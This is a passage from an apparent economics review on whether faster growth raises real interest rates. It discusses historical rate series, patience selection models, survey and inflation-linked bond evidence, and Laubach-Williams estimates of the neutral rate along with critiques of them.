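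The return on farmland is the yearly rent divided by the price of the land. Rents tend to rise with prices, so this is roughly a real return, but it leaves out any expected rise in real rents. If buyers after 1750 expected rents to grow 1% a year faster than prices, their expected real return was one percentage point higher than the recorded one. The recorded returns could therefore miss part of any increase due to growth, though one point is small compared with the fall from about 10% in the thirteenth century.

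Most of the fall in returns that Clark describes happened before 1750, when English growth was slow by later standards. Something other than growth was therefore already lowering returns by several percentage points, and it may have continued to do so during the Industrial Revolution. If it did, growth could have raised real rates by the one or two points that theory predicts, and rates could still have ended up lower than before. How plausible this is depends on what the other influence was.

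### Safer debt and better markets

Governments may have become safer borrowers. The recorded rates are what borrowers promised to pay, so they include compensation for expected losses. If a ruler had a 6% chance each year of a default that wiped out half the debt, lenders would have wanted about three extra percentage points. Removing that risk would close the gap between the predicted and actual rates for the nineteenth century. Rogoff and colleagues think falling default risk was probably important and point out that rulers debased their coins less often over time, but they do not estimate how much the lower risk reduced rates.

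There is evidence that this is not the whole explanation. Schmelzing built a separate series from the debt of whichever country was considered the safest borrower at the time, moving from Venice and Genoa to Spain, Holland, Britain, Germany and the United States. This series also falls, even though it contains no default on principal in 707 years. But the debt may not always have seemed safe, since lenders in 1400 could have demanded compensation for a default that never came. Hindsight could also affect the choice of when to switch countries. For example, the series leaves Venice in 1509, just after a disastrous military defeat, and lenders at the time did not know what would happen next, as a historian does.

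The decline in returns on land is harder to explain by default risk. Stefanski and Trew (2023), in *Selection, Patience, and the Interest Rate*, cite Clark's argument that the risk of English land being expropriated was low and stable for centuries. They also show that rates on private mortgages in continental Europe declined. They go too far in saying that a lower chance of expropriation would reduce interest rates only if expropriation became less likely in bad times. This is true of the average return investors earn after losses, but a promised rate falls whenever expected losses fall. Default risk probably explains some of the decline in government rates, but not most of the decline in returns on English land.

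Better financial markets are another possible explanation, because investors accept a lower return on something they can sell easily. Rogoff and colleagues consider it almost certain that government bonds became easier to trade, but they lack the regular data on trading costs needed to measure the effect. As early as 1434, investors in Venice traded public debt with a face value of more than 28% of the city's GDP. Schmelzing's data also include 454 personal loans to rulers that lenders could not resell, and easier resale cannot explain why their rates declined at a similar pace to those on other debt. Better markets might have lowered all rates by bringing more savings to borrowers, but this is still conjecture.

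### Did people become more patient?

Stefanski and Trew take the Ramsey rule as correct and conclude that impatience must have fallen. In their model, patient parents save more and raise more children, since children are partly an investment in the future. The children inherit their parents' patience, so patient families gradually make up more of the population.

In the model, small differences in patience compound over generations. A family's share of the population grows in proportion to the weight it places on the next generation, 25 years ahead. If one family's weight is 0.20 and another's is 0.22, equivalent to impatience of about 6.4% and 6.1% a year, the second family grows 10% more each generation. After 28 generations, or 700 years, it has grown about fourteen times as much as the first.

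They compared this model with one in which everyone is equally patient. When they included the actual growth of population and income, the model with equal patience predicted that real rates would rise by more than two percentage points between 1300 and 2000, while the model with selection for patience predicted a fall of more than six. Across three versions of the model, selection accounts for 59% to 69% of the average decline.

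There is evidence for parts of the mechanism. Experiments and surveys show that patience varies between people, and studies of Danish and Bangladeshi families find that children resemble their parents in patience. English wills from 1585 to 1638 show that richer fathers left more surviving children. In a German survey of 17,452 people, each extra point of self-rated patience on a ten-point scale was associated with only about 0.01 to 0.03 more children. Stefanski and Trew's model also roughly reproduces the rise in British investment up to 1800, which they did not use to set it up.

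Nobody measured patience in 1300, so Stefanski and Trew used their model to infer its spread at that time from modern surveys. The model shows only that selection could have produced a large decline in impatience.

Patience also cannot easily explain the whole fall in real rates. In the table above, implied impatience is −1.0% after 1914, which would mean people valued future satisfaction more than present satisfaction. Setting σ at 2 raises the figure to about zero, which is still very low. For the twentieth century, at least, some other influence, such as wartime inflation or demand for safe assets, must have lowered the rate on government debt.

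Growth itself might make people more patient. *The Impact of Growth on the Transmission of Patience* (Delli Gatti, Grazzini and colleagues, 2025) proposes that faster growth raises interest rates, which benefits savers and encourages parents to teach their children patience. Greater patience would later push rates back down. The paper's historical test uses Schmelzing's data and defines patience as growth minus the real rate. If growth rises and the real rate does not, measured patience increases by definition, so the test cannot show whether the Ramsey rule is right.

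### Wars and expectations

War could have hidden the effect of growth if borrowing for the wars against France kept rates high before 1815 and peace then lowered them. The British break in 1814 fits this explanation, though the independent British series does not confirm it. In an earlier version of their paper, Rogoff and colleagues noted that long periods of unusually low rates were generally times of relative peace. But between 1694 and 1913, half of a typical shock to rates disappeared in about two years, so wartime borrowing can explain high rates in particular decades but is unlikely to have hidden a permanent increase for a century. A lasting decline in the danger of war could have hidden such an increase by making debt safer, but Rogoff and colleagues only suggest this as a possibility.

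Perhaps nobody expected growth to accelerate. A saver in 1800 who expected incomes to stay flat had no reason to save less. This is also conjecture, since there are no surveys of expectations from the period, but it is reasonable. The change was gradual, and governments did not publish GDP figures. Economic historians still disagree about whether England had escaped its old limits on income well before 1800, as Clark and McComb describe, and people living at the time are unlikely to have had a clearer view.

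Lack of foresight can explain why rates did not rise, but not why they fell. This explanation is also less plausible for later periods. By 1900 several generations had seen incomes grow, and a buyer of ten-year bonds only had to expect another decade of growth. After 1945 growth was fast and widely expected, yet the average real rate since 1914 is the lowest of the four periods.

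## Does the link appear when growth and inflation expectations are taken from surveys and inflation-linked bonds?

The link does appear in survey and bond data, which are available for recent decades. Professional forecasters report their long-run forecasts of growth and inflation, and inflation-linked bonds have an observable real yield. Using data from up to 89 countries, Chow and colleagues find that an extra percentage point of expected growth is associated with a real rate about half a percentage point higher. But expected growth accounts for only a small part of the movement in real rates, and the data do not establish that growth is the cause.

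### How poor measurement could hide the link

Most of the historical studies forecast inflation from past inflation. Chow and colleagues object that this ignores what people know about the future. They give the example of September 2023, when US inflation over the previous year was 3.7% but professional forecasters expected 2.7% for the year ahead.

The example makes the older method look worse than it is. A forecast based on past inflation equals last year's inflation only if inflation has no tendency to return to normal. Hamilton and colleagues estimated that tendency from the data. With the values from the earlier illustration of their equation (c = 1% and φ = 0.5), inflation of 3.7% produces a forecast of 2.85%, close to what the professionals expected. The method suits ten-year bonds less well, because one year's inflation is a poor predictor of the average over the next ten.

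An error in expected inflation becomes an error in the real rate, the variable researchers want to explain. If the error is unrelated to growth, it weakens the correlation but does not change the slope on average. The slope changes only if the error is related to growth. For example, if inflation is falling as an economy recovers from a recession, a forecast based on past inflation will be too high, so the real rate will look too low just when people expect fast growth. If inflation is rising during the recovery, the error goes the other way. Better inflation forecasts should therefore make a true link easier to detect, but there is no general reason for them to turn a negative relation into a positive one.

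Errors in expected growth do more damage, because they pull the estimated slope toward zero:

estimated slope = true slope × V / (V + E)

Here V is the variance of true expected growth and E is the variance of the measurement error. The formula holds if the error is unrelated to true expectations and to the real rate. If E is three times V, for example, the estimated slope is a quarter of the true one. Studies that use realised growth have a large E because unforeseen booms and recessions count as errors. Surveys reduce E but do not eliminate it, since the forecasters surveyed are not the investors whose trades set bond prices.

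### Forecasts and bond yields from up to 89 countries

Chow and colleagues took ten-year forecasts of GDP growth, consumption growth and inflation from Consensus Economics, which surveyed professional forecasters about the long run twice a year until 2014 and quarterly after that. They measured ten-year real rates in two ways. For 14 countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Brazil, they used the real yields on inflation-linked bonds. For a much larger group of countries, they subtracted forecast inflation from nominal bond yields.

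The theory is about safe rates, so they also subtracted an allowance for the risk of default. They based it on the price of credit default swaps, contracts that insure a bond against default, which they had for 62 countries. They then estimated two equations:

real rate = α + β × expected growth

change in real rate = α + β × change in expected growth

If the Ramsey rule holds and nothing else that affects the real rate is related to expected growth, β equals 1/σ. The first equation compares levels, so it uses differences between countries as well as changes over time. The second removes constant differences between countries. Chow and colleagues trust the second more because a constant error in a country's real rate cancels out.

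The table below gives the slopes and R² from their November 2023 draft. Standard errors are in brackets, and R² is the share of the variation in real rates that the equation accounts for.

| Comparison | GDP growth and real yields | Consumption growth and real yields | GDP growth and nominal yields minus forecast inflation | Consumption growth and nominal yields minus forecast inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
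| Levels | 0.60 (0.08), R² 0.21 | 0.65 (0.07), R² 0.27 | 0.19 (0.04), R² 0.01 | 0.19 (0.04), R² 0.01 |
| Change since the last survey | 0.99 (0.26), R² 0.06 | 0.50 (0.22), R² 0.02 | 0.42 (0.12), R² 0.01 | 0.23 (0.09), R² 0.01 |
| Change over two years | 0.41 (0.15), R² 0.03 | 0.44 (0.15), R² 0.05 | 0.33 (0.16), R² 0.01 | 0.28 (0.15), R² 0.02 |
| Change over five years | 0.40 (0.18), R² 0.03 | 0.63 (0.14), R² 0.10 | 0.89 (0.22), R² 0.04 | 0.82 (0.21), R² 0.08 |

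All sixteen slopes are positive, and all but one are significant at the 5% level. The twelve slopes for changes average 0.53. Taken literally, this average implies that σ is about 1.9. That is near the top of the range economists usually assume, so real rates respond to growth about as weakly as that range allows.

Measurement error may explain part of this weakness, but the evidence is mixed. Suppose true expected growth typically changes by 0.1 points between surveys and by 0.5 points over five years, and each survey has an independent error of 0.1 points. By the formula above, a true slope of 1 would appear as about 0.33 between surveys and 0.93 over five years. The slopes based on nominal yields do rise over longer periods, from 0.42 to 0.89 for GDP and from 0.23 to 0.82 for consumption. With real yields, however, the slope for consumption rises only from 0.50 to 0.63, and the slope for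 GDP falls from 0.99 to 0.40.

In levels, the slope is three times as large with real yields as with nominal yields. Chow and colleagues suggest that the inflation surveys differ from what investors expect, and that default risk is hard to measure in emerging economies, which are more common in the larger sample. But noise in the real rate would lower the slope only if the noise were related to expected growth.

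### The allowance for default

The default adjustment could create errors that are related to growth. Chow and colleagues subtract the whole probability of default from a bond's yield, even though they assume that lenders recover 60% of what they are owed after a default. They should subtract only the expected loss, which is 40% of that probability. For example, if insuring a bond against default costs 1% of its value a year, their formula gives a 22% chance of default over ten years, so they subtract more than 2 percentage points a year. That is more than twice the expected loss, which is about 1% a year, the same as the price of the insurance.

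In levels, this mistake probably makes the slope too small, because emerging economies tend to have both faster expected growth and more default risk, and the formula makes their safe rates look too low. It would also help to explain why the constant in the equation for GDP growth and real yields is −2.09, when in the Ramsey rule that constant is impatience, which should be positive. The estimated equation implies a safe real rate of about −0.9% for a country with expected growth of 2%.

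When the link is estimated from changes in the variables, the mistake can make the slope too large. Suppose a crisis raises the price of default insurance from 1% to 2% and the bond's yield also rises by one point. The safe rate has not changed, but the formula's estimate of it falls by roughly a point. Forecasters tend to expect less growth in a crisis, so expected growth and the estimated safe rate would fall together even if neither affected the other.

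Chow and colleagues also tried subtracting only the price of the insurance, which avoids the problem, and the results were still significant in the same direction. This supports the sign of the slopes but not their exact size. They write that some adjustment is essential, so the result depends on separating safe rates from default risk, which is difficult in many of these countries.

### What American forecasters expect

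*Does Slower Growth Imply Lower Interest Rates?* (Leduc and Rudebusch, 2014) had earlier found zero correlation between American forecasts of long-run growth and real rates. It used the Blue Chip survey of business economists, which has included long-run forecasts since 1986, and compared the average forecast of GDP growth five to ten years ahead with the average forecast of the short-term real rate over the same years. Forecasts that far ahead should be little affected by the business cycle, so the forecast real rate should be close to what forecasters believe r* to be. From 2012 to 2014, the forecasters lowered their expectations of long-run growth but slightly raised their forecasts of the real rate.

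Official forecasts, by contrast, do link growth and real rates. In the long-run forecasts of the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which go back to 1996, the two have a correlation of about 0.5. Members of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee lowered their estimate of the long-run real rate from 2.3% to 1.7% between the start of 2012 and 2014, and according to the June 2014 minutes, slower potential growth was a factor in most of the latest revisions. These forecasts are not independent evidence for the theory, because the officials used the theory to make them. The CBO, for example, named slower potential growth as a main reason for forecasting lower interest rates.

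Leduc and Rudebusch thought the private forecasters might be naive. But the forecasters might also have believed that other influences offset the effect of growth on real rates, or that growth has no effect. Saving could be one such influence. Leduc and Rudebusch point out that much research finds higher saving rates where growth is faster, the opposite of what the Ramsey rule suggests. Firms in a fast-growing economy would still want to invest more, but the extra saving would pay for some of that investment and hold the real rate down.

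They concluded that interest rates might turn out higher than the official forecasts, but for several years rates did not exceed them. Halperin recalls in an interview with Benzell and Fradkin, *Basil Halperin*, that long-term real rates were at record lows in 2021. This episode alone does not show that the officials were right about growth, since many other things could have lowered rates.

The Blue Chip result and the one from Chow and colleagues may be compatible. An R² of 0.03 is equivalent to a correlation of 0.17, and an R² of 0.10 to one of 0.32. If the 28 years of Blue Chip data were independent observations, a measured correlation of zero would be consistent with a true correlation of up to about 0.37. Forecasts change slowly, so the years are not independent and the margin of error is wider.

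Leduc and Rudebusch tested whether forecasters expect growth and real rates to move together, while Chow and colleagues tested whether investors demand higher yields when forecasters expect more growth. Bond yields are better evidence about actual interest rates, because investors lose money when they are wrong. The Blue Chip data are still evidence against any claim that the link is so obvious that professional economists rely on it.

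### Is the positive slope robust?

Chow and colleagues left out observations in which expected GDP growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys or the real rate changed by more than three. They say that when these observations are included, the slopes keep their signs and most remain significant. Leaving out large changes in the real rate usually pulls a slope toward zero, so the exclusions are unlikely to explain the positive result on their own. But they remove many crises, when the default adjustment is least reliable, and they limit the estimates to the effect of small revisions to expected growth.

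The sample has 183 five-year changes in real yields, about 13 for each of the 14 countries, but they overlap so much that they provide less evidence than their number suggests. With quarterly surveys, consecutive changes share all but three months of their five years. A country with 13 changes has eight to twelve years of data, enough for only one or two separate five-year periods. The standard errors allow for the similarity between one survey and the next, but such corrections are often too small when a sample contains so few separate periods.

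The standard errors make no comparable allowance for similarities between countries at the same date. If growth revisions had a correlation of 0.5 between any two of the 14 countries, and the part of rate changes that growth does not explain did too, the true standard errors would be about twice as large. The five-year slope for consumption, 0.63, would remain just significant, but the slope for GDP, 0.40, would not.

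Real rates probably share a common trend across countries. Haver Analytics charts Federal Reserve Board estimates of the neutral rate for eleven advanced economies. Their average fell for about 25 years to roughly −0.3% after the financial crisis, then recovered to about 1.2%, and the American estimate followed a similar path. If growth forecasts in these countries also fell together, the data are closer to one observation of a decline than to fourteen independent ones.

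The usual solution is to compare countries only with each other at the same date, which removes anything that affects all of them equally. The equations in the 2023 draft do not do this, so their estimates of growth's effect may include the effects of other worldwide changes, such as ageing. But the adjustment would also remove any true effect of world growth, which is much of what researchers want to find. In open capital markets, world growth should move real rates everywhere, while one country's growth should matter much less. There are probably too few data to separate the effect of world growth from the effects of other worldwide changes.

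Differences between countries also make the slopes in levels harder to interpret. The 14 countries with inflation-linked bonds include Brazil, Mexico, South Africa and Chile as well as Japan, Germany and Italy. Emerging economies tend to have faster expected growth, and they may also have higher real rates because of inflation risk or a shortage of domestic saving. A few of them could account for much of the slope, just as Australia accounted for most of the correlation across countries in the data of Hamilton and colleagues. The slopes for changes are better evidence because permanent differences between countries cannot affect them.

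It is also unclear whether better measurement explains why these results support the link more than the historical ones do. The inflation-linked yields all date from 1985 or later. For 1985 to 2017, Borio and colleagues found a positive correlation of 0.37 between growth and real rates across 19 countries, even though they estimated expected inflation from past inflation. The period might therefore matter more than the type of data. Applying both methods to the same countries and years would be a proper test.

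### Did faster growth follow higher real yields?

Expectations can be wrong, so Chow and colleagues also compared real yields with the growth that followed. They matched year-end yields from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada to GDP growth over the life of each bond, and found a positive relation for bonds of ten, fifteen and twenty years. Using pooled data from the four countries, they calculated that a ten-year real yield of 1.6% in the United States at the end of 2022 would predict growth of 2.6% a year over the following decade, while a yield of −0.2% in Britain would predict 0.7%. These figures imply that growth is roughly one percentage point higher for each extra point of real yield.

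Chow and colleagues present this as evidence that investors' growth expectations were rational, but warn against taking the numbers seriously. None of the four countries has more than three complete, non-overlapping decades of data, and those decades are mostly the same across countries. The American series for twenty-year bonds has only four starting dates, from 1999 to 2002. Real yields and growth both declined over the period, so any other variable with a downward trend would also have seemed to predict growth. The comparison is consistent with the theory but adds little to the evidence from surveys.

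### Does higher expected growth cause higher real rates?

Expected growth and real rates could move together even if expected growth doesn't affect rates. A government that borrows to build roads may raise both. Forecasters may see a rise in yields as a sign of a strong economy and raise their growth forecasts. A recession lowers expected growth and leads the central bank to cut rates, which can affect the ten-year yield. Other influences would make the effect of expected growth on rates look too small, such as when a central bank raises rates to reduce inflation and forecasters then expect less growth.

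Chow and colleagues planned to solve this problem with patents. Leonid Kogan and colleagues had estimated the value of new patents from the rise in a company's share price when it receives one. A run of valuable patents should raise expected growth, and its timing should have little to do with government borrowing or monetary policy. The plan was to estimate how much patent news changes growth forecasts, then test whether real rates respond to the changes that patent news explains. The result is causal only if patents affect real rates through expected growth alone. This is debatable, since a valuable invention can also make future incomes less certain, which would lower the real rate.

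The abstract of the 2023 draft says that higher growth expectations "cause" higher real rates, but the section on patents contains only a sentence about the plan and the words "In progress". A December 2024 version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, makes the same causal claim in its abstract, but bases it on cross-country data on real rates and growth expectations and does not mention patents there.

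The paper's newest version dates from June 2026. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (revised July 2026), summarise the paper as finding that medium-term real rates are positively correlated with both expected and realised growth across countries. They do not mention a patent test either. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, also describes the finding as a correlation. "Correlation" is the safer description because regressions on survey forecasts cannot rule out the other explanations.

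Andrews and Farboodi say their results differ from those of earlier studies because the earlier studies used shorter-term rates, other measures of expected inflation, or both. This cannot explain the Blue Chip result, which is based on inflation forecasts and covers the period five to ten years ahead.

### A positive slope and a small share

The slope measures how much the real rate changes when expected growth changes by one point. R² also depends on how much expected growth varies:

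R² = β² × variance of expected growth / variance of the real rate

A steep slope can therefore occur with a low R² if expected growth varies little. For five-year changes in GDP forecasts and real yields, the slope of 0.40 and the R² of 0.03 imply that changes in expected growth were typically a little under half as large as changes in the real rate. Expected growth explained little of the change in real rates because forecasts moved less than rates, and because each point of expected growth moved the rate by less than a point.

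Measurement error lowers R² as well as the slope. If half the variance in measured growth revisions were error, the true slope would be 0.80 and growth would explain 6% of the variation. If half the variance in measured rate changes were error too, growth would explain 12%. The same corrections to the five-year results for consumption would raise the slope from 0.63 to 1.26 and the share of variation explained from 10% to 40%. Even under these generous assumptions, other influences would account for most of the movement in real rates.

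Halperin told Benzell and Fradkin that US long-term real rates had risen two or three percentage points from their pandemic low. If real rates rise by 0.5 points for each point of expected growth, expected growth would have had to rise by four to six points to explain that increase. Long-run growth forecasts rarely change by even half a point between surveys, so most of the increase must have had another cause, unless investors expect far more growth than forecasters do.

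Using the same slope, a finance ministry that lowers its long-run growth forecast from 2.5% to 2% would lower its real-rate forecast by a quarter of a percentage point. That adjustment is reasonable, but it would remove very little of the uncertainty about future borrowing costs. Growth could matter much more if expectations changed by many percentage points at once, as Chow and colleagues argue they would before transformative AI. The low R² is not evidence against that argument, but the slope was estimated from much smaller changes and might be different for such a large one.

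## How is the neutral rate estimated, and how much of it comes from growth?

In the best-known estimates of r*, slower trend growth accounts for about half of the fall in the United States since 1990, a much larger role than growth had in the survey data. But the model behind these estimates assumes a link between growth and r*. Estimates from methods without that assumption also show a large fall, but they do not identify growth as the cause.

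### The Laubach-Williams model

*Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest* (Laubach and Williams, 2001; journal version 2003) proposed the model that most later work builds on. In the model, output weakens when the real interest rate is above r*, and inflation falls when output is below potential. If output keeps weakening at a real rate of 2%, r* is probably below 2%.

The first equation concerns the output gap, the percentage difference between actual and potential GDP:

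output gap = weighted sum of the last two gaps − b × (real rate − r*) + shock

The real rate and r* are averages over the previous two quarters. *Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest after COVID-19* (Holston, Laubach and Williams, 2023) estimates b at 0.075 for the United States in the current version of the model. If the real rate is one percentage point above r* for two quarters, output in the next quarter is 0.075% lower. The weights on past output gaps sum to 0.936, so the gaps fade slowly, and keeping the rate one point above r* would eventually lower output by about 1.2%.

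The second equation links inflation to the output gap:

inflation = weighted average of past inflation + 0.074 × last quarter's output gap + shock

If output is 2% above potential, inflation rises by about 0.15 percentage points in the next quarter. The original version also included oil and import prices.

The third equation describes r* itself:

r* = c × g + z

Here g is the trend growth rate of potential output and c measures how strongly r* responds to it, like 1/σ in the Ramsey rule. Everything else that affects r*, such as ageing, foreign saving or public debt, goes into z. The model uses no data on these influences. It treats g and z as random walks, so each changes by a random amount every quarter and has no tendency to return to an earlier level.

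### How the Kalman filter works

Nobody observes potential output, g or z directly, so Laubach and Williams estimate them with a Kalman filter. Each quarter, the filter uses the current estimates to forecast GDP and inflation, then revises the estimates by a fraction of the forecast error. The fraction is small when the data are noisy, because most errors then reflect temporary shocks.

*Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest Redux* (Laubach and Williams, 2015) gives an example from the years after 2008, when GDP fell sharply but core inflation hardly moved. A large output gap should have lowered inflation, so the filter attributed much of the fall in GDP to potential output. Between mid-2008 and mid-2009, it lowered its estimate of the level of potential output by 2.25% and its estimate of trend growth by nearly half a percentage point.

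The recovery then lowered the estimate of r* further. With the Federal Reserve's rate near zero and inflation around 1.5%, the real rate was about 3.5 points below the earlier r* estimate of 2%. The model predicted a rapid rebound, which did not come, so the estimate fell to 0.5% by mid-2009 and to about zero by the end of 2010. A temporary obstacle to spending that lasted several years would have produced the same fall in the estimate, and the model would have treated the fall as permanent.

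The pandemic violated the original model's assumptions that shocks are of a normal size and unrelated from one quarter to the next. The New York Fed stopped publishing the estimates and resumed in May 2023 with a revised model. It allows the shocks of 2020 to be about eight times their usual size in the United States, so the filter gives those quarters little weight. It also adjusts potential output for the strictness of government restrictions.

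### How much of the link is assumed?

Suppose c is 1, z is 0.5% and trend growth falls from 3% to 2%. The third equation lowers r* from 3.5% to 2.5% as soon as the filter's estimate of trend growth falls to 2%, regardless of what has happened to saving or investment.

Now suppose growth has no effect on the true r*, which remains at 3.5%, and the central bank keeps the real rate there. The model treats this rate as one percentage point too high and predicts that output will be 0.075% lower. Output does not weaken, but the typical quarterly shock to output is about 0.45%, six times the prediction error, so the filter corrects its estimate of r* slowly. In the original estimates, it removed nearly 10% of its error in r* each quarter, so about half of that error would remain after seven quarters.

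Eventually z would rise by one point and r* would return to 3.5%. The estimate of r* would then be right, but the breakdown would show a one-point fall from slower growth and a one-point rise from other influences. In this model, the contribution of growth is always c multiplied by the change in g, so only the estimate of c can provide evidence that the link exists.

| Version | How z behaves | Estimate of c |
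|---|---|---|
| 2001, United States | returns to an average | 0.97 |
| 2001, United States | random walk | 1.06 |
| 2015, United States | random walk | 1.3 |
| 2015, United States | returns to an average | 2.0 |
| 2023, United States | random walk | 1.14 |
| 2023, Canada | random walk | 1.13 |
| 2023, euro area | random walk | 0.98 |

These estimates are all positive and of the size theory predicts. The 2023 US estimate has a standard error of about 0.33, which implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.8. The euro area estimate has a standard error of about 1, so the data are consistent with no link.

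Even the American interval is probably too narrow. When z is a random walk, r* and g both drift, so they can appear related by chance, as the long historical series can. Laubach and Williams considered standard errors for c invalid in that case and reported none in 2001. The 2023 paper reports test statistics for c, although z is still a random walk.

Making z return to an average avoids this problem, but then every lasting change in r* has to come from growth. Real rates had fallen a long way by the 2015 exercise, and c rose to 2.0 because only a larger response to growth could account for the fall. With no growth, the same equation implies a neutral rate of −3.3%, which would require negative impatience in the Ramsey rule.

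*Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest* (Holston, Laubach and Williams, 2016) fixed c at 1 because the relationship between growth and r* was "not well identified in the data". Its results therefore provide no evidence about whether growth affects r*. This version, published in 2017, became the benchmark for many central banks. The 2023 version estimates c again.

Trend growth may also have varied too little to be informative. In the 2001 estimates, the 90% interval for its variability included zero. When Laubach and Williams held trend growth constant, so that it could not explain any change in r*, the model fitted the data about equally well.

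### The split between growth and everything else

The table below divides changes in r* into the part due to trend growth and the rest, in percentage points. Laubach and Williams published this split for the 2015 version. For the 2023 version, the growth column is the published change in g multiplied by c.

| Economy and period | Change in r* | Due to trend growth | Due to everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
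| United States, 1990–2007 (2015 version) | −1.3 | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| United States, 2007–early 2015 (2015 version) | −2.3 | −1.1 | −1.2 |
| United States, 1990–2007 (2023 version) | −1.1 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| United States, 2007–2019 (2023 version) | −1.4 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Canada, 1990–2007 (2023 version) | −0.9 | −1.0 | +0.1 |
| Canada, 2007–2019 (2023 version) | −1.0 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Euro area, 1990–2007 (2023 version) | −0.3 | −0.6 | +0.3 |
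| Euro area, 2007–2019 (2023 version) | −1.8 | −0.8 | −1.0 |

Growth accounts for about half of the fall in the neutral rate (r*) between 1990 and 2019 in the United States, two thirds in Europe and almost all in Canada. In *Measuring the World Natural Rate of Interest*, Wynne and Zhang (2016) applied a similar model to the world and attributed nearly half of the variation in r* to trend growth. Their result is weak confirmation because it comes from the same kind of equation.

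Uncertainty about c alone makes any estimate of how much growth contributed to the fall in the US neutral rate between 1990 and 2019 very imprecise. The slowdown in trend growth would account for about a fifth of the fall if c were 0.5, and more than three quarters if c were 1.8.

The split also depends on how one measures growth. In the 2023 version, American trend growth fell from 3.3% in 1990 to 2.8% in 2007. Over the same period, professional forecasters' average forecast of growth six to ten years ahead, collected by Consensus Economics, rose from 2.4% to 2.8%, before falling to 2.0% by 2019. If these forecasts replace g and c stays at 1.14, growth raises r* by about half a point between 1990 and 2007 and lowers it by about 0.9 points between 2007 and 2019. Growth's share of the total fall in r* since 1990 then drops to less than a fifth. With five-year-ahead forecasts from the International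 Monetary Fund, the share is a little under half. Both sets of forecasts are closer than g to the expected growth in the theory, because g comes from a statistical procedure that nobody was using in 1990.

Replacing GDP with GDP per person made little difference to the 2015 estimates of r*, so the model cannot show whether population growth affects real rates the same way productivity growth does.

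### How precise are the estimates?

The standard error of the American r* estimate averages 1.2 percentage points in the 2023 version, and is 1.6 points for the latest quarter, for which the filter has no later data. The estimate for early 2023 was 0.8%, so a 95% interval runs from about −2.3% to 3.9%. This interval is wider than the estimated fall in r* since 1990. For the euro area, the latest standard error is 5.2 points, so the interval includes almost any plausible value of r*. Holston and colleagues stopped estimating r* for Britain because the relation between real rates and the output gap had become too weak in the British data.

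*The Rise and Fall of the Natural Interest Rate* (Fiorentini, Galesi and colleagues, 2019) explains why the estimates are so imprecise. If output barely responds to the real rate, it provides almost no information about whether that rate is above or below r*. If inflation barely responds to the output gap, it provides almost no information about potential output. In either case, the data cannot separate g from z. In US estimates, both responses are close to zero.

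They also found that most of the uncertainty would remain even if the coefficients in the equations were known exactly. A longer sample would improve the estimates of b and c, but r* would still be uncertain because each quarter's data contain so little information about it. Several other studies of the model and its variants, including one by Kurt Lewis and Francisco Vazquez-Grande, report similarly wide margins of error.

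### Does the method exaggerate z?

Buncic (2019), in *Econometric issues with Laubach and Williams' estimates of the natural rate*, argues that the large role of z results from the estimation method. Maximum likelihood, the standard method, often estimates the variability of slow-moving components as exactly zero even when it is positive. It did so for both g and z in the 2001 paper, so Laubach and Williams estimated each component's variability in a separate step, using tests for sudden shifts in the data.

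Buncic found that the 2017 version estimates how much z moves using an equation that does not match the final model. Buncic then applied the procedure to simulated data in which z never changes. In one set of simulations, the estimated ratio that determines how much z moves averaged 0.029, almost the same as the 0.030 found in the actual data. Correcting the equation reduced the estimated typical quarterly change in z from 0.15 percentage points to 0.004. Over thirty years, random quarterly changes of 0.15 points typically add up to about 1.6 points, while changes of 0.004 points add up to about 0.04.

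If Buncic is right, r* in the 2017 version equals trend growth, so growth would account for all the movement in r*. This would give the theory little support, because it follows from fixing c at 1 and removing z. Buncic also argues that the filter overreacted to the recession and that trend growth after 2009 was only about a quarter of a point lower than in the 2002–2007 expansion. If so, growth would explain all of a very small fall in r*, and the low interest rates of the 2010s would need another explanation.

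Holston and colleagues responded in an appendix to the 2023 paper. They corrected an error in the timing of trend growth, crediting Buncic, and added a missing term. They reported that these changes had only minor effects on r*. They also removed one of the mismatches between the two equations by estimating c. But the equation used to estimate the variability of z still contains a constant that Buncic had objected to. With data up to 2019, the typical quarterly change in z in the revised model is still 0.15 points. The appendix therefore does not settle whether z really moves that much.

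Two of Buncic's other criticisms concern r* as a whole. Starting the American sample in 1972 instead of 1961 makes the estimate of r* negative at the end of the period. The central bank's interest rate is also an input to the filter, so a change in policy can shift the estimate. If the bank cuts rates and the estimate then falls, the cut itself may have caused part of the fall.

### Methods that do not impose the link

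Estimates of r* fall even without the equation that links it to trend growth, so that link matters mainly for explaining the fall. In 2015, Laubach and Williams took potential output from another model and let r* drift independently of trend growth. Their estimate fell from 4.1% in 1990 to 2.4% in 2007 and −1.4% in early 2015, a larger decline than in the standard version. Holston and colleagues got a similar result with the Congressional Budget Office's figures for potential output.

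Fiorentini and colleagues use a simpler method, which divides the real interest rate into a lasting part, r*, and a temporary part. It gives much more precise estimates than the Laubach-Williams model when output and inflation respond weakly. They applied it to 17 advanced economies from 1891 to 2016 and found that r* fell until the 1960s, rose until around the end of the 1980s and then fell again. Of the possible causes they related to real rates, productivity growth had a negligible role, while risk and the age of the population mattered more.

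The added precision comes from assuming that the real rate keeps returning to r*. Laubach and Williams object that methods based on the interest rate alone mistake long periods of loose or tight policy, such as the 1970s and early 1980s, for changes in r*. Part of the rise and fall that Fiorentini and colleagues find may therefore reflect the fight against inflation, which would also make a link with productivity growth harder to detect.

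Lubik and Matthes (2015), in *Calculating the Natural Rate of Interest*, compare the Laubach-Williams model with a flexible statistical model that imposes fewer theoretical restrictions. They define r* as the flexible model's forecast of the real rate five years ahead. For the second quarter of 2015, they estimated r* at 0.5%, while the Laubach-Williams estimate was slightly below zero. Their method does not assume that r* follows growth, but it also does not show how much of r* comes from growth.

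Bond prices and surveys can be used to estimate the neutral rate without a model of output. The real yield that investors expected on American inflation-linked bonds five to ten years ahead fell from 2.5% in 2007 to 0.6% in 2019. Such yields include a term premium, so Christensen and Rudebusch use a model of bond yields to separate it from the short-term real rates that investors expect. *Survey Measures of the Natural Rate of Interest and Long-Run Policy Rate* (Hartley, 2026) instead uses central banks' surveys of market participants in the United States, the euro area, Britain and Canada, and these measures also declined before the pandemic. The agreement between bond prices and surveys makes a fall in r* more credible, but it doesn't show why investors and survey respondents expected lower rates.

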